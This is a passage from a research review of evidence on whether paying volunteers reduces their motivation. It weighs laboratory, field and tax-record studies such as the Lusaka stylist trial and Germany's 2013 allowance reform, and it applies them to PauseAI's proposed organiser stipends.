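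Free entry did worst of the offers without a wage, and significantly worse than a certificate or a plain request. An online survey experiment suggested that mentioning free entry had probably crowded out people's wish to help. So a benefit in kind is not necessarily safer than cash.

The students had no particular attachment to the conference before they got the email, so the experiment is a fair test of recruiting strangers, but we can't learn much from it about paying someone who has already run a branch for a year.

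### Blood donors in Gothenburg

Mellström and Johannesson tested Titmuss's claim on 262 students at Gothenburg University. They asked each student to take the health examination required to give blood in Sweden. They offered one group no payment, a second group 50 kronor (about $7), and a third group the choice of keeping the 50 kronor or giving it to a children's cancer charity. Those who agreed filled in a health form on the spot and took a bus to the hospital for the physical part.

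| Share who agreed | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor, with the charity option |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 43% | 33% | 44% |
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| Men | about a third | about a third | about a third |

The fall from 43 to 33 per cent among all the students could be chance. The evidence for crowding out comes from the 153 women and is moderately strong. Their result is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level in a simple comparison, but narrowly misses that level when the analysis accounts for the students' faculties.

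Mellström and Johannesson had not predicted that women and men would differ. They tested whether the two followed different patterns and found that they did, but the test covered faculty as well as payment. Faculty mattered a lot among the men, since only two of the 32 at the Faculty of Education agreed to the examination, whatever the offer. Some of the difference between the sexes may therefore have little to do with money.

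A later experiment found that men were more sensitive than women to how they were paid. In *Gender differences in motivational crowding out of work performance*, Benndorf, Rau and Sölch (2019) first paid people for each unit of work and then switched to a single fixed payment. Performance dropped because some of the men cut their effort sharply, while the women kept working well. The two experiments measure different things, but together they give a group no good reason to expect women to respond worse to a stipend than men.

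Of the students who were offered the charity option and agreed to the examination, 20 of the 26 women and nine of the 13 men gave the money to charity. A campaign group could copy this at little cost by letting volunteers return the stipend or give it away. The stipend would still help those who need it, and the others could show that they weren't working for the money.

Two features of the design limit what we can learn from it about committed volunteers. Agreeing to an examination is only the first step towards giving blood several times a year, so the American Red Cross's gift-card trial, which counted actual donations, is more relevant. Because they wanted to study new donors, Mellström and Johannesson also excluded 98 students who had given blood in the past five years, the people most like a group's existing volunteers.

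### Effort that other people can see

If people help partly to look good, payment should do more harm when others are watching. Ariely, Bracha and Meier tested this in *Doing Good or Doing Well?* (2009). Participants pressed keys on a keyboard, and each press increased a donation to charity. Some also earned money for themselves. Some worked in private, while others knew they would have to tell the group how they had done.

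People worked harder for a well-regarded charity when others would find out. Paying them raised their effort in private but had little effect in public. The researchers found a similar pattern in a gym experiment where people rode exercise bikes for charity.

This is good evidence for image motivation, because the private and public versions differed only in visibility. It also suggests that how others see a person matters more than how she sees herself, at least in a key-pressing task that lasts a few minutes. Otherwise, payment would have worked poorly in private too.

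Campaigning is mostly public work, but a passer-by who takes a leaflet doesn't know whether the person handing it out gets €175 a month, while other volunteers in the branch may well know. If image is the problem, a group should worry most about how a stipend looks to fellow volunteers, and clearly explaining why some people receive one could do more good than paying a larger sum.

In a laboratory experiment by Kahn, Chib and a colleague, participants decided whether to put up with physical discomfort for charity. They agreed more often when the charity got more, and also when they were paid themselves. But when they were paid, a bigger donation to the charity swayed them less. If stipends affected volunteers the same way, a campaign group would get more work but might not notice until the money ran out that its volunteers had become less responsive to the cause.

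### When a reward covers only part of what people give

Paying volunteers for some of their hours might make them less willing to work the others unpaid, and the most generous volunteers would have the most unpaid work to cut. *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?* (Lancker, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed around this possibility and gives the example of a volunteer who is suddenly paid for half her hours.

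In villages in northern Senegal, 2,058 people each decided twice how much money to keep and how much to give to a village mosque, school or clinic. In the plain game, they started with 1,200 CFA francs, about half a day's farm wage. In the rewarded game, they started with 1,000 and got another 200 if they gave at least 200. Giving more than 200 earned nothing extra, so a person who would have given 500 anyway had no financial reason to give a different amount.

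Many people still gave a different amount when there was a reward. Among those who gave between 200 and 1,000 francs in the plain game, the average gift was 13 per cent lower with the reward, at 386 francs instead of 441. The reward did raise giving among the least generous, the 116 people who gave under 200 francs in the plain game, from an average of 65 francs to 246. But such people were rare, and the average gift across the whole sample fell from 475 francs to 410.

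The 13 per cent fall in gifts may partly reflect that people had less cash in hand at the start of the rewarded game. As a share of the most they could give, the average gift barely moved, from 40 to 41 per cent, so perhaps they were giving away the same fraction of a smaller amount. Lancker and colleagues reply that having less cash would have lowered gifts whichever game came first, whereas the fall appeared mainly when the rewarded game came second.

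But the order of the games may also have distorted the result. Interviewers were supposed to toss a coin to decide the order, yet 69 per cent of people played the plain game first, and the researchers suspect that some interviewers skipped the toss. If people give less in any second game, perhaps because they feel they have given enough, this imbalance would exaggerate the effect of the reward. Allowing for that cuts the estimated fall to about 36 francs, or 8 per cent. Alternatively, the reward may reduce giving more when people have already given without one. Each person played only two games, so the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to groups like PauseAI, which introduced stipends after volunteers had already been working without them.

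Larger donors also cut their gifts by more, which Lancker and colleagues take as a sign that people with more goodwill have more to lose. Part of this is probably chance, because someone who happens to give unusually much in one game will tend to give less in the other, whatever the rules. The pattern was about equally strong whichever game came first, which fits both explanations.

Lancker and colleagues cite Wollbrant and colleagues (2022), among others, for the idea that a private reward can reduce the satisfaction of giving, but they call the earlier evidence mixed. They say support for crowding out comes mainly from surveys, laboratory studies with students and cases where people buy something and donate at the same time, while field experiments have found crowding out, crowding in and no effect.

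### What the pooled studies add

Reviews that combine many experiments can show whether the famous results are typical, but they measure different outcomes. The 1999 review by Deci, Koestner and Ryan found that tangible rewards reduced later interest. It grew out of a design that Deci introduced in 1971, in which college students worked on a puzzle in three sessions and some were paid for solutions in the second. In the third session nobody was paid, and the students who had been paid earlier spent less time on the puzzle than the others. The outcome in this design is what people do in their free time after payment ends, whereas Gneezy and Rustichini measured what people did while the offer still stood.

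The 1999 review also found larger losses of interest among young children than among college students, so its average probably overstates the loss for adults. In the early experiments that Gneezy and Rustichini summarise, people stayed interested when they received a fixed sum regardless of what they did, or when the reward came as a surprise. The result for fixed sums is mildly reassuring about stipends, though PauseAI's stipend depends on putting in the hours.

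*Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) looks at performance instead, pooling 40 years of research. People with more intrinsic motivation performed better whether or not they also had an incentive. Their motivation mattered less when the incentive depended directly on performance than when the link was loose. Incentives better predicted how much people did, while intrinsic motivation better predicted how well they did it. Much of this evidence is correlational, and it comes largely from schools and workplaces. Still, it suggests that volunteers' own motivation remains important to their performance when they receive a loosely tied payment such as a stipend, and that a group that pays per event should expect more events and monitor their quality.

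The effect of pay also seems to depend on how interesting the task is. Weibel, Rost and Osterloh (2010) pooled experiments on performance pay and found that it improved work on dull tasks and tended to harm work on interesting ones. Campaigning involves both kinds of task, so on this evidence a group could more safely pay people to stuff envelopes than to plan a protest.

The newest review, *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025), combined experiments in which 2,894 farmers, fishers and other people who look after natural resources made 44,540 decisions about conservation. On average, people conserved more while they were paid, and after payment ended they conserved no less than they would have if they had never been paid. Payment worked better when local people benefited from the conservation than when outsiders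 did.

These results go against the more pessimistic theories and come from adults who face such choices in real life. But they made these decisions in experimental games, and Vorlaufer and colleagues have doubts about how well the games capture crowding out and how far the findings generalize. Someone who conserves a forest also has a more direct interest in the outcome than someone who campaigns for an international treaty.

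IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* similarly concludes from research on blood donation and other voluntary work that well-designed incentives can increase such activity without much crowding out, depending on how an organisation presents them and whether people are used to them. The drop at 1% in Israel is probably real, since it appeared twice, but paying people to do something useful does not usually have this effect. The drop is specific to very small payments in a setting where nobody expected to be paid.

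### People who already care, over months

Researchers had approached almost all of these participants, and unlike campaign volunteers, few had given up anything for the cause beforehand. *The Interactive Effect of Incentive Salience and Prosocial Motivation on Prosocial Behavior* compares people with weaker and stronger motives, using three experiments with 2,203 adults and a fundraising campaign among 22,468 university alumni. Drawing attention to an incentive worked better among people with little motivation to give than among people with a lot. A group might therefore put the stipend near the top of an advertisement aimed at outsiders and mention it less prominently to its regular volunteers.

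That fits the Senegalese result, in which the reward raised the gifts of the least generous and lowered those of most others. Applying averages from student samples to a group like PauseAI is therefore risky. If payment mainly motivates people who care little, and nearly everyone in the group cares a great deal, a stipend will add less than the averages suggest. It could still help committed people who are short of time or money, but no one in these experiments received enough to replace the pay from a shift at work.

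The harder problem is that the experiments are short, which can make extra pay look more effective than it is. Uri Gneezy and John List hired people to enter data for a university library and to raise money door to door, and gave some of them higher wages as a gift. Those workers put in considerably more effort than the others for the first few hours, but after that there was no difference. The employer would have got more for the same budget by paying everyone the ordinary wage.

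A bad first reaction may fade just as quickly. The students who gave up on a test when offered a tenth of a shekel had only 45 minutes to get over the insult, whereas a PauseAI volunteer would work about 208 hours over a six-month term. By the second week she may have stopped thinking about the money. But over several months she may also come to treat her work for the branch as a badly paid job, which an experiment that ends the same afternoon could not show.

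## Longer field experiments, including what happens when payment stops

Some experiments have lasted long enough to show whether people's first reaction to a payment persists, and a few researchers kept measuring how much people helped after the payments stopped. Most of these studies were in health programmes or among blood donors, where help is easy to count.

### A year of condom sales in Lusaka

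Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack (2014), in *No margin, no mission*, followed 771 hairdressers and barbers in Lusaka, Zambia, for a year from December 2009. A public health organisation had trained them to talk to customers about HIV and to sell female condoms in their shops. Most customers did not know the product, so selling it required some explanation.

The researchers divided the city into small areas and randomly assigned each area to one of four offers. Stylists in the first group got no reward for sales, which an earlier version of *No margin, no mission* calls a standard volunteer contract. For each pack of two condoms sold, the second group earned 50 kwacha (10% of the retail price) and the third earned 450 kwacha (90%). The fourth group earned no money, but for each pack sold, a visitor from the health organisation stamped a star on a thermometer-shaped chart labelled as a measure of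 the stylist's contribution to the community's health.

| Offer | Reward per pack | Condoms sold in a year if all 771 stylists had this offer |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer contract | None | 10,686 |
| Small margin | 50 kwacha | 11,938 |
| Large margin | 450 kwacha | 12,504 |
| Stars | One star | 22,496 |

Stars doubled sales, while the differences between the volunteers and the two paid groups could easily be due to chance. The stars' effect came on top of regular praise, since staff visited every shop once a month, thanked the stylist for her hard work and told her how many people might have had safer encounters because of her sales.

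To check whether the thermometer was simply a good advertisement, Ashraf and colleagues gave some of the other salons one that looked the same but showed average sales rather than the salon's own. It had no effect. According to J-PAL's *The Role of Incentives in the Distribution of Public Goods in Zambia*, a summary by a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, the stars also worked better where more neighbouring salons had them, probably because stylists compared their charts.

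The 90% margin came to very little money. At the sales in the table, an average stylist on that offer would have earned about 3,650 kwacha in the year, which was less than a dollar and not much more than the price of one haircut. So the trial compares two sizes of token payment, and we can't learn from it what a sum like €175 a month would do.

The Lusaka experiment does, however, directly test the claim that token payments do harm. The best estimate is that the small margin slightly raised sales, and Ashraf and colleagues can rule out a fall of more than 2.2 packs. They point out that this is only 0.12 standard deviations, compared with the 0.54 that Gneezy and Rustichini found for small payments. But sales varied so much between shops that any change looks small in standard deviations. Volunteers sold only about seven packs each, so a fall of nearly a third would still fit the data. The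 result makes a drop as large as the Israeli charity collectors' 36% unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible.

Money did raise sales among the poorest stylists, for whom it was worth more. If the same is true of campaigning, a group with ten stipends to give would get more effort for its money by asking about applicants' finances as well as judging their merit.

To measure how much each stylist cared about the cause, the researchers gave everyone 12,500 kwacha during training and let them donate any part of it to a hospice for HIV patients. Stylists who gave more than the median later sold about 3.4 more packs. They also responded more to the stars, although a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. According to J-PAL, high pay also worked better for the more motivated stylists. The experiments with Senegalese villagers and university alumni suggested the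 opposite, so a campaign group can't safely assume that its keenest members will respond either more or less to money than others do.

The trial also shows that retention can be a poor measure of effort. Of the 747 stylists who joined, only 58 formally quit, so about 92 per cent stayed for the full year. Yet 62 per cent of those who attended the training bought no packs beyond the required first dozen. By the end of the year, staff had stopped visiting 218 salons because they had failed to find the stylist three times in a row, though all 218 were still officially in the programme.

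### Gift cards for blood donors

A payment can increase contributions to one programme by more than it increases total contributions. In *Rewarding Altruism*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2011) worked with the American Red Cross in a trial of nearly 100,000 people, some of whom were told they would get a $5, $10 or $15 gift card if they gave blood at a particular drive. People offered a card were more likely to donate, and the likelihood rose with the card's value.

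Some of these donors would otherwise have given blood somewhere else. Suppose a drive with gift cards collects 20 more pints than usual, but eight of them come from people who skipped a drive in the next town. The Red Cross has then gained only 12 pints. (The figures are invented, but the trial found displacement of this kind.) Other donors came earlier than they would have and then stayed away for a while. *Rewarding Volunteers*, the published version of the study, reports no long-term effect in either direction.

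News of the cards also spread. When the Red Cross told some people about the offer, others it had not told became more likely to donate too. Lacetera and colleagues found that the people donors brought along added to the cards' total effect and displacement reduced it, but the cards still increased donations overall.

Stipends could plausibly displace volunteers from other groups, since AI risk groups recruit from a small pool of interested people. If a stipend persuades someone to leave another AI safety group, or to stop organising for a climate campaign, PauseAI would see the organiser it gained but not the other group's loss. IZA World of Labor describes this switching between good causes as a more general worry than crowding out.

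The shift in timing could also mislead a group. An organiser who knows that her stipend ends in June may bring forward a July event. The group might then see a quiet July and conclude that paying her had reduced her motivation, when she had only done the work early.

### After the last payment

Academic journals depend on referees, experts who assess submitted papers, usually unpaid and often late. *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor, 2014) describes an experiment that tested ways to speed up 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*. One group had six weeks to write their reports, a second had four weeks, and a third had four weeks and earned $100 for meeting the deadline. A fourth group was told that the journal would publish how long each referee took.

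With the six-week deadline, the median referee took 48 days. The four-week deadline alone cut this to 36, even though missing it had no consequences, and the $100 cut about eight more days. The money had little or no effect on the quality of the reports or on how many referees agreed to write one. Ashraf and colleagues estimate that $100 is about 0.1 per cent of an assistant professor's annual salary, so a payment can change behaviour without meaningfully changing someone's income. The threat of publication had a smaller effect, mostly on tenured professors, who responded less to the cash.

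When the payments ended, referees who had received them were no slower than those who had worked to the four-week deadline for free. They lost the extra speed but remained as willing to review as before, as Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts. This counts against the idea that payment permanently changes what people value.

For a campaign group, the deadline may be more useful than the money. It cost the journal nothing and saved more days than the $100 did. PauseAI expected part of its stipend's effect to come from having an agreement, and the result with referees is some of the best evidence that a clear expectation can have a large effect without payment.

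In *A study of incentives in charitable fundraising*, Haruvy and Popkowski Leszczyc (2021) assigned more than 300 volunteers in an online fundraising campaign to five incentive conditions and tracked their effort on a special website for two months. High payments brought in the most money, but after the payments stopped, volunteers who had received high payments were less inclined to volunteer in future.

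This is the most worrying result for a six-month stipend, because it concerns people who had signed up to help a cause and then lost their pay. But it comes from a survey, and nobody checked whether they later volunteered less. Fatigue may also explain the result. The best-paid volunteers raised the most, and after two months of asking for donations, they may not have wanted to do it again soon, whatever they thought about money.

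Referees also have reasons to continue that fundraisers lack. An economist who turns down every request risks annoying an editor who will later decide on her own papers. Fundraisers are the better comparison for a PauseAI organiser, who can stop answering messages after losing her stipend without harming her career.

In the Red Cross trial, donors who received a surprise gift card were less likely to give blood afterwards than donors who got nothing. Lacetera and colleagues suspect that the surprise weakened the donors' own reasons for giving. This could be a quirk of one subgroup, since surprise rewards did no harm in the early laboratory experiments and the published Red Cross results show no lasting effect overall. The finding matters here because these donors came without expecting a reward and then received one, much like an organiser who has run a branch unpaid for a year and then gets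 a stipend.

### Who applies, and how hard they work

Advertising a stipend can change who applies before it changes how anyone works. In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) studied this in Uganda, where the development organisation BRAC was recruiting local people as community health promoters to bring basic health care to their neighbours' homes. She varied the earnings that potential applicants heard about.

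*Financial Incentives as Signals* reports a 2012 recruitment experiment with 4,863 potential applicants and a second experiment that asked 6,845 women how earnings affected their view of the job. Higher advertised earnings drew 36% more applicants and made posts easier to fill. But people also took high pay as a sign that the job did less good for the community, and the most public-spirited candidates were less likely to apply. Candidates like these made the best hires, staying longer and performing better.

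In Zambia, the same trade-off was avoidable. Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee, in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, varied whether a national recruitment drive for nurses mentioned career benefits. The benefits attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but only among the less talented. The able applicants they drew in cared as much about helping others as the rest, so an employer that selects well need not lose anything. Career benefits are not a stipend, but the lesson for a campaign group is similar, in that the damage depends on how carefully it chooses its volunteers.

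PauseAI's preference for proven volunteers should help here, because most of them will have shown that they care before anyone offers them money. The Ugandan problem would return if the group used stipends to attract newcomers, who have no record to check.

Wagner, Asiimwe and Levine (2020), in *When Financial Incentives Backfire*, randomly assigned community health workers in Uganda either to sell a treatment for childhood diarrhoea door to door and keep the profit, or to deliver it free. These workers already had the role, so the incentive could affect their effort but not who applied. The sellers stood to earn more from each visit, but they visited substantially fewer households. Qualitative evidence pointed to a social penalty for selling but not for free delivery.

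Pay may be only part of the reason. Selling medicine to a poor family is harder than giving it away, and a health worker who expects several refusals has good reason to stay at home. The trial therefore compares two different jobs as well as two ways of rewarding them. An organiser on a stipend, who gives out leaflets and asks passers-by only for their attention, is more like the workers who gave medicine away, while a fundraiser on commission would be closer to the sellers.

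It can also matter who else gets paid. *Financial Incentives in Multi-Layered Organizations* (Deserranno, Caria and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in a large public health organisation in Sierra Leone, where incentives produced the most output when a frontline worker and her supervisor shared them equally. PauseAI's terms give the whole stipend to the organiser, but an organiser also needs someone to answer questions, find speakers and notice when she is struggling. If a volunteer does this, the next €175 may be better spent on that volunteer than on another organiser.

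A trial in Uganda tested the payment closest in form to PauseAI's. Okech, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of financial compensation structures on community health worker performance*, compared fixed stipends with performance pay among 1,104 community health workers over nine months. Each worker's package was worth about $20 a month, but the mix differed by site.

| Site | Fixed stipend | Performance pay |
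|---|---|---|
| Mpigi | 100% | None |
| Wobulenzi | 70% | 30% |
| Kira and Masajja | 50% | 50% |
| Budadiri | 30% | 70% |

Okech and colleagues conclude that performance pay worked best when it made up 30% to 50% of the package. At 70%, performance improved more, but workers were more stressed and fewer stayed. Workers on the pure stipend had a stable income but reached fewer people. More than 95% of all workers stayed, so no payment scheme could have improved retention much.

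The detailed results are more mixed. Compared with the control site in Kira, family planning coverage fell by about 13 percentage points on the pure stipend and rose by 6 or 7 points where performance pay was 30% or 70%. But in the household survey, the share of young children with up-to-date vaccinations fell by 12 points in the 30% site and by 8 in the 70% site. Each mix other than the even split had only one site, so a local vaccine shortage would look the same as an effect of pay. The trial also had no unpaid group, so it provides some evidence on how to divide $20 but none on whether to pay it. The researchers came from Uganda's health ministry and Living Goods, the charity that ran the programme.

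Workers needed four to five months to get used to performance pay. If a campaign group added targets to a six-month stipend, recipients would barely have got past the confusion before the stipend ended.

### Awards and votes

Recognition did better than money in Lusaka, and it has also kept volunteers contributing to Wikipedia, where many new editors soon leave. *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2016) reports an eleven-month experiment with 4,007 new editors of the German-language edition. Each month, Gallus screened out vandals and advertisers, then randomly chose 150 of the roughly 370 remaining newcomers to receive an award. Each winner got a small graphic called an "Edelweiss with Star" on their talk page and a mention on an official list.

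The award increased the share of editors who were still active the following month by 20%, and the share still contributing to articles by 13%. Winners remained more likely than the others to be active in each of the next four quarters. The extra effort that List and Gneezy got from a surprise pay rise disappeared much sooner. Since editors use pseudonyms, the award could hardly have helped anyone's career.

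Award winners also did more of the tedious behind-the-scenes work, such as coordination and maintenance. Gallus thinks the award may have led them to see themselves as members of the community. That effect would be useful to a campaign group, which usually has more people willing to speak at a rally than to update the mailing list.

Some of the later difference may come from further awards, since experienced editors chose the recipients of two higher levels from the earlier winners. The award also seemed rare. Winners read that there had been more than 4,000 newcomers that month, but not that about four in ten of those who passed the screening would get one. A small group couldn't create that impression, because in a branch with a dozen members, everyone would soon notice if five of them had a medal.

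Giving volunteers a say is another cheap option. The charity Kinderherzhilfe, which supports children with heart problems, invited people to colour greeting cards for a summer fair, and 190 volunteers came, most of them students. Some learned that they could vote on how the charity would spend the proceeds, and others that they could later look up how much their own cards had sold for. In 45 minutes, the voters coloured 44.6% more cards than people who had neither option, and the feedback group coloured 36.5% more. The quality was about the same. Both methods worked especially well among people who did not enjoy the colouring.

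The whole event took about an hour and a half, so this result, like those of the one-day experiments with cash, doesn't show whether the effect lasts. But a vote is very easy to repeat. PauseAI could let its local organisers decide how to spend a few hundred euros each quarter, and it would lose very little if the enthusiasm wore off.

### Why these results are milder

In the one-day experiments, small payments sometimes led people to give up. This happened much less in the longer trials. In Lusaka, the effect of both margins stayed close to zero every month from the beginning, so the figures do not suggest that people took offence at first and then got over it.

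A better explanation is that the money meant different things to the two groups. Hairdressers take payment from customers all day, so earning a margin on a sale is normal to them. The Israeli students had no reason to expect a commission. AI risk volunteers are more like the students, since most joined groups in which nobody at their level was paid.

Many people in the longer trials were also doing so little unpaid that payment could hardly reduce their effort. This applies to stylists who sell nothing without a reward, and to most people who hear from the Red Cross, who were probably not about to give blood that week. PauseAI's stipend, by contrast, would go to people who already give several hours a week. Results are more mixed for people who were already helping, such as the referees, the fundraisers and the donors with surprise gift cards.

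Health work and blood donation also differ from campaigning because their results can be counted. An organiser may spend three weeks trying to get a meeting with a member of parliament who never replies, and have nothing to count at the end. Refereeing is a closer match because it is skilled, hard to judge from outside and easy to put off. But each report is a separate job with a deadline, so the referee experiment is better evidence for something like PauseAI's microgrants than for a monthly stipend.

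Campaigners also have opponents who may question their sincerity if they are paid, whereas few people would doubt a blood donor's sincerity over a $10 gift card. An experiment in Hong Kong that paid students to attend a protest is closer to the campaigners' situation, though it did not pay them month after month.

None of these trials randomly gave some volunteers a fixed monthly stipend and others nothing. A lottery for PauseAI's ten stipends would be too small to measure the effect reliably. Suppose 60 per cent of unpaid organisers stay for six months and a stipend raises that to 70 per cent, which would be a very good result. A trial would need roughly 360 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At €1,050 for each six-month stipend, the paid group alone would cost about €378,000.

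## Tax records and surveys of volunteers who receive allowances

Some governments hold records on thousands of people who receive volunteer allowances, so a change in the law can serve as a natural experiment far larger than any trial a campaign group could afford. Surveys also cover unpaid volunteers and include questions about hours, but the paid and unpaid volunteers may have differed before any allowance was paid.

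### Germany raises its allowance by €300

Germany, like the Netherlands, lets organisations pay volunteers a small sum tax-free. About one German volunteer in ten received some money in 2014. One allowance covers instructors, such as sports coaches. A smaller one covers other charitable work, such as serving as a club's treasurer. In 2013 a law meant to encourage volunteering raised the instructor limit from €2,100 to €2,400 a year and the general limit from €500 to €720.

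The old instructor limit equals PauseAI's stipend. The reform raised the limit by about 14%, or €25 a month, worth roughly three hours' work at the minimum wage Germany introduced in 2015. That was hardly enough to let anyone give up a shift at work, so the reform mainly tests whether volunteers stay longer when the reward itself grows.

Tassi and Voorintholt studied the reform using a random 5% sample of German tax returns. They followed instructors whose allowance began between 2008 and 2012 until they stopped or the data ended in 2018. They compared people receiving €2,100, whose pay the old limit may have held down, with people receiving €1,000 to €2,000, whose organisations could already have paid them more. If money keeps people volunteering, exits among those on €2,100 should have fallen after 2013 relative to the other group.

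The timing of the reform did not depend on how keen any coach was, but organisations still decided whether to pay the extra money. In a smaller matched sample of people who had been receiving €2,100, about 70% moved to the new maximum in 2013. The main comparison therefore measures what happened to people who could get a raise, whether or not they got one.

### Measuring who leaves

A hazard rate is the chance that someone leaves at the end of a year if she has stayed until then. If 100 coaches start together and 30 leave after the first year, the hazard rate for that year is 30%. If 14 of the remaining 70 leave after the second year, the hazard rate for that year is 20%. Hazard rates let researchers compare volunteers who have served for the same number of years.

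Tassi and Voorintholt model the hazard rate in year *a* of someone's volunteering as

h(a) = h₀(a) × exp(λ_t + γ·max + δ·max·post + controls)

Here h₀(a) is the pattern of leaving that everyone shares, and λ_t captures anything that made a particular calendar year unusual. *Max* equals 1 for people on €2,100 and 0 for the others, and *post* equals 1 from 2013 onwards. Before the reform, the exit rate of people on €2,100 was exp(γ) times that of the others, and exp(δ) is the factor by which this ratio changed afterwards. If exp(δ) is 1, the reform made no difference, and a value below 1 would mean that the raise helped to keep people.

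The estimate was about 1.1, from 9,467 observations, and chance could easily explain its difference from 1, which would mean no effect. Taken at face value, the data are consistent with anything from about 5% fewer exits to about 29% more. Even 5% fewer exits would be a small gain. At that rate, if a fifth of volunteers normally leave each year, offering 100 volunteers €300 more each would keep one or two extra people, at a cost of up to €30,000 a year.

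| Comparison | Change in relative exit rate | Could easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructors, no controls | 1.11 | Yes |
| Instructors, all controls | 1.10 | Yes |
| Instructors, adjusted for how fast each group thins out | 1.04 | Yes |
| Instructors with more than one period of volunteering | 0.94 | Yes |
| General volunteers (€500 to €720) | 1.28 | No |

The German estimates show no sign that a modest raise makes poorer volunteers in particular more likely to stay. They were 1.25 and 1.29 in the two lower income groups and 1.05 and 0.95 in the two higher ones, and none differs clearly from 1. In Lusaka, by contrast, the poorest hairdressers responded best to the money.

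The result for general volunteers looks more worrying for a campaign group, whose organisers are more like club treasurers than football coaches. The limit for general volunteers rose by 44%, and people at the old limit then became relatively more likely to leave. However, the same law also changed the liability of volunteer board members and the rules on organisations' reserves, which matter more to people in administrative roles, so the main analysis concentrates on instructors.

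### When a raise looks like an exit

The tax returns show how much allowance someone received but not which organisation paid it. Tassi and Voorintholt therefore treat an unchanged sum as a sign that someone is still in the same position. If the sum changes, they record the end of a "spell", because the person may have moved to another organisation. They make an exception for people whose allowance went from the old maximum to the new one in 2013.

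The exception misses some raises. A coach counts as having left if her club waited until 2014 to raise her allowance to €2,400, or raised it only to €2,250 in 2013, even if she never stopped coaching. Both errors make the reform look worse at keeping people than it was. One robustness check is supposed to exclude people who got the increase late, but it has the same estimate and the same 9,467 observations as the full sample, so it offers little reassurance.

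The old limit may also have hidden changes in pay that became visible after 2013. For example, a club might pay a coach by the session, up to the tax-free maximum, for sessions worth €2,300 one year and €2,250 the next. Under the old rules she would have received €2,100 in both years, which looks like one unbroken spell, but under the new rules her allowance changes, which looks like an exit.

This way of counting also casts doubt on evidence that generous stipends keep volunteers. Before the reform, people on €2,100 were about 30% less likely to end a spell in a given year than people on smaller sums. But a sum at the legal maximum tends to stay the same, while a sum of €1,400 can become €1,500 without the volunteer leaving. The higher-paid volunteers also differed from the others in their giving and earnings. They donated about €240 more a year to charity, although they earned about €7,500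 less in their jobs. Survey data also show that volunteers on higher allowances are more likely to work in organisations with paid staff, who may make it easier to stay.

In the tax data for 2012, the average spell was 2.0 years for people on €2,100 and 1.2 years for those on less. In a separate national survey, paid volunteers had been in their activity for almost eleven years on average. The figures should differ somewhat, because the tax data on allowances start only in 2007 and the survey includes many people on smaller sums. But a gap this large suggests that many spells ended in the tax records while the volunteer carried on. Some people also fail to declare an allowance on which they owe no tax, and they too would seem to have stopped.

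### The rise in exits just after the reform

A simpler model that covers only 2012 and 2013 found a much larger rise in exits among the best-paid, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The model estimates differences in percentage points, and Tassi and Voorintholt converted its result to about 1.5 to compare it with the other figures, although it is not a ratio of exit rates as they are. Converting it back gives a shift of about 40 percentage points between the two groups.

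Only about 16 of those points came from a rise in exits among the best-paid. The other 24 came from a fall in exits among people on less than €2,100, who had no new maximum to move up to. Exits in that group probably fell because its spells were short, so by 2013 most people with changeable allowances had already dropped out of the comparison, leaving those with the steadiest allowances. Late raises could also account for some of the 16 points.

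The two groups shrink at different rates, so the researchers tested how much this mattered for the main model by repeating the analysis with invented reform dates. The ratio was 1.00 when they pretended that the reform had come after 2009, 1.16 after 2010 and 1.27 after 2011, although the limit had not changed. Subtracting the 2010 pattern from the real one leaves the 1.04 in the table, so there is little reason to think that the raise drove instructors away.

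The researchers also compared 250 volunteers who had all received €2,100 in 2012. In 2013, 177 of them received €2,400 and 73 stayed at €2,100. Those who got the raise were about 24 percentage points less likely to end their spell before 2014. This suggests that higher stipends help keep volunteers, but the researchers treat the result with caution because the two groups may have differed already. The coding could also produce this result, since anyone among the 73 who got the raise a year late would be counted as having left.

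Together, the estimates make a large benefit from the extra €300 unlikely. They are less informative about a small benefit or loss, because the errors in counting exits are probably just as large.

### Hours, earnings and donations

The tax data don't include hours, so they wouldn't show a coach cutting her sessions from three a week to one if her allowance stayed the same. To examine hours, Tassi and Voorintholt compared the national survey's 2009 and 2014 rounds. Volunteers in the band that includes the instructor maximum reported no more hours after the reform than before. However, the bands are wide, and the comparison is not limited to people who received a raise.

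The higher limit also did not seem to bring in many new people. The share of taxpayers with an allowance of €1,000 to €3,200 rose steadily from 2007 to 2018, with no jump in 2013.

Volunteers' donations to charity did not rise, though they might have if volunteers felt uncomfortable about receiving more money. Donations fell by an average of €14 a year, and volunteers are unlikely to have given away more than about €60 of the extra €300. Earnings from regular jobs did not change detectably either, but that estimate is uncertain by thousands of euros, so the study could not have detected someone giving up a few hours of paid work.

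In the richest quarter of households, the best-paid volunteers' annual earnings had fallen almost €18,000 behind those of the comparison group by 2018. An extra €300 can hardly have caused that, so at least among these households, the two groups' earnings probably diverged for other reasons.

To interpret these results, Tassi and Voorintholt use a model in which payment reduces the satisfaction of volunteering. Someone who does an amount *v* of volunteering for an allowance *w* gets satisfaction from only

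(1 − ρw) × v

where ρ measures how much each euro spoils the work for her. If ρ were 0.0001, for example, an allowance of €2,100 would leave 79% of the work's value intact, and €2,400 would leave 76%. She also has more to spend. Below a critical value of ρ, the extra money wins and she volunteers more, taking some of the time from her job. Above it, the loss of satisfaction wins, and she volunteers less, works more and gives more to charity.

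Finding no change in volunteering, earnings or donations could mean that ρ is close to its critical value, where the two forces cancel out. It could also mean that the raise was too small for anyone to care about, and the researchers accept that they cannot tell these explanations apart.

This model assumes that the 2,101st euro does as much damage as the first. But people might lose motivation simply by becoming paid volunteers, as Gneezy and Rustichini thought, and lose little more as the sum rises. Everyone in the German comparison was already receiving at least €1,000 a year, so any such loss had already happened. The reform is therefore better evidence about raising a stipend from €175 to €200 a month than about introducing one.

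### Swiss political volunteers

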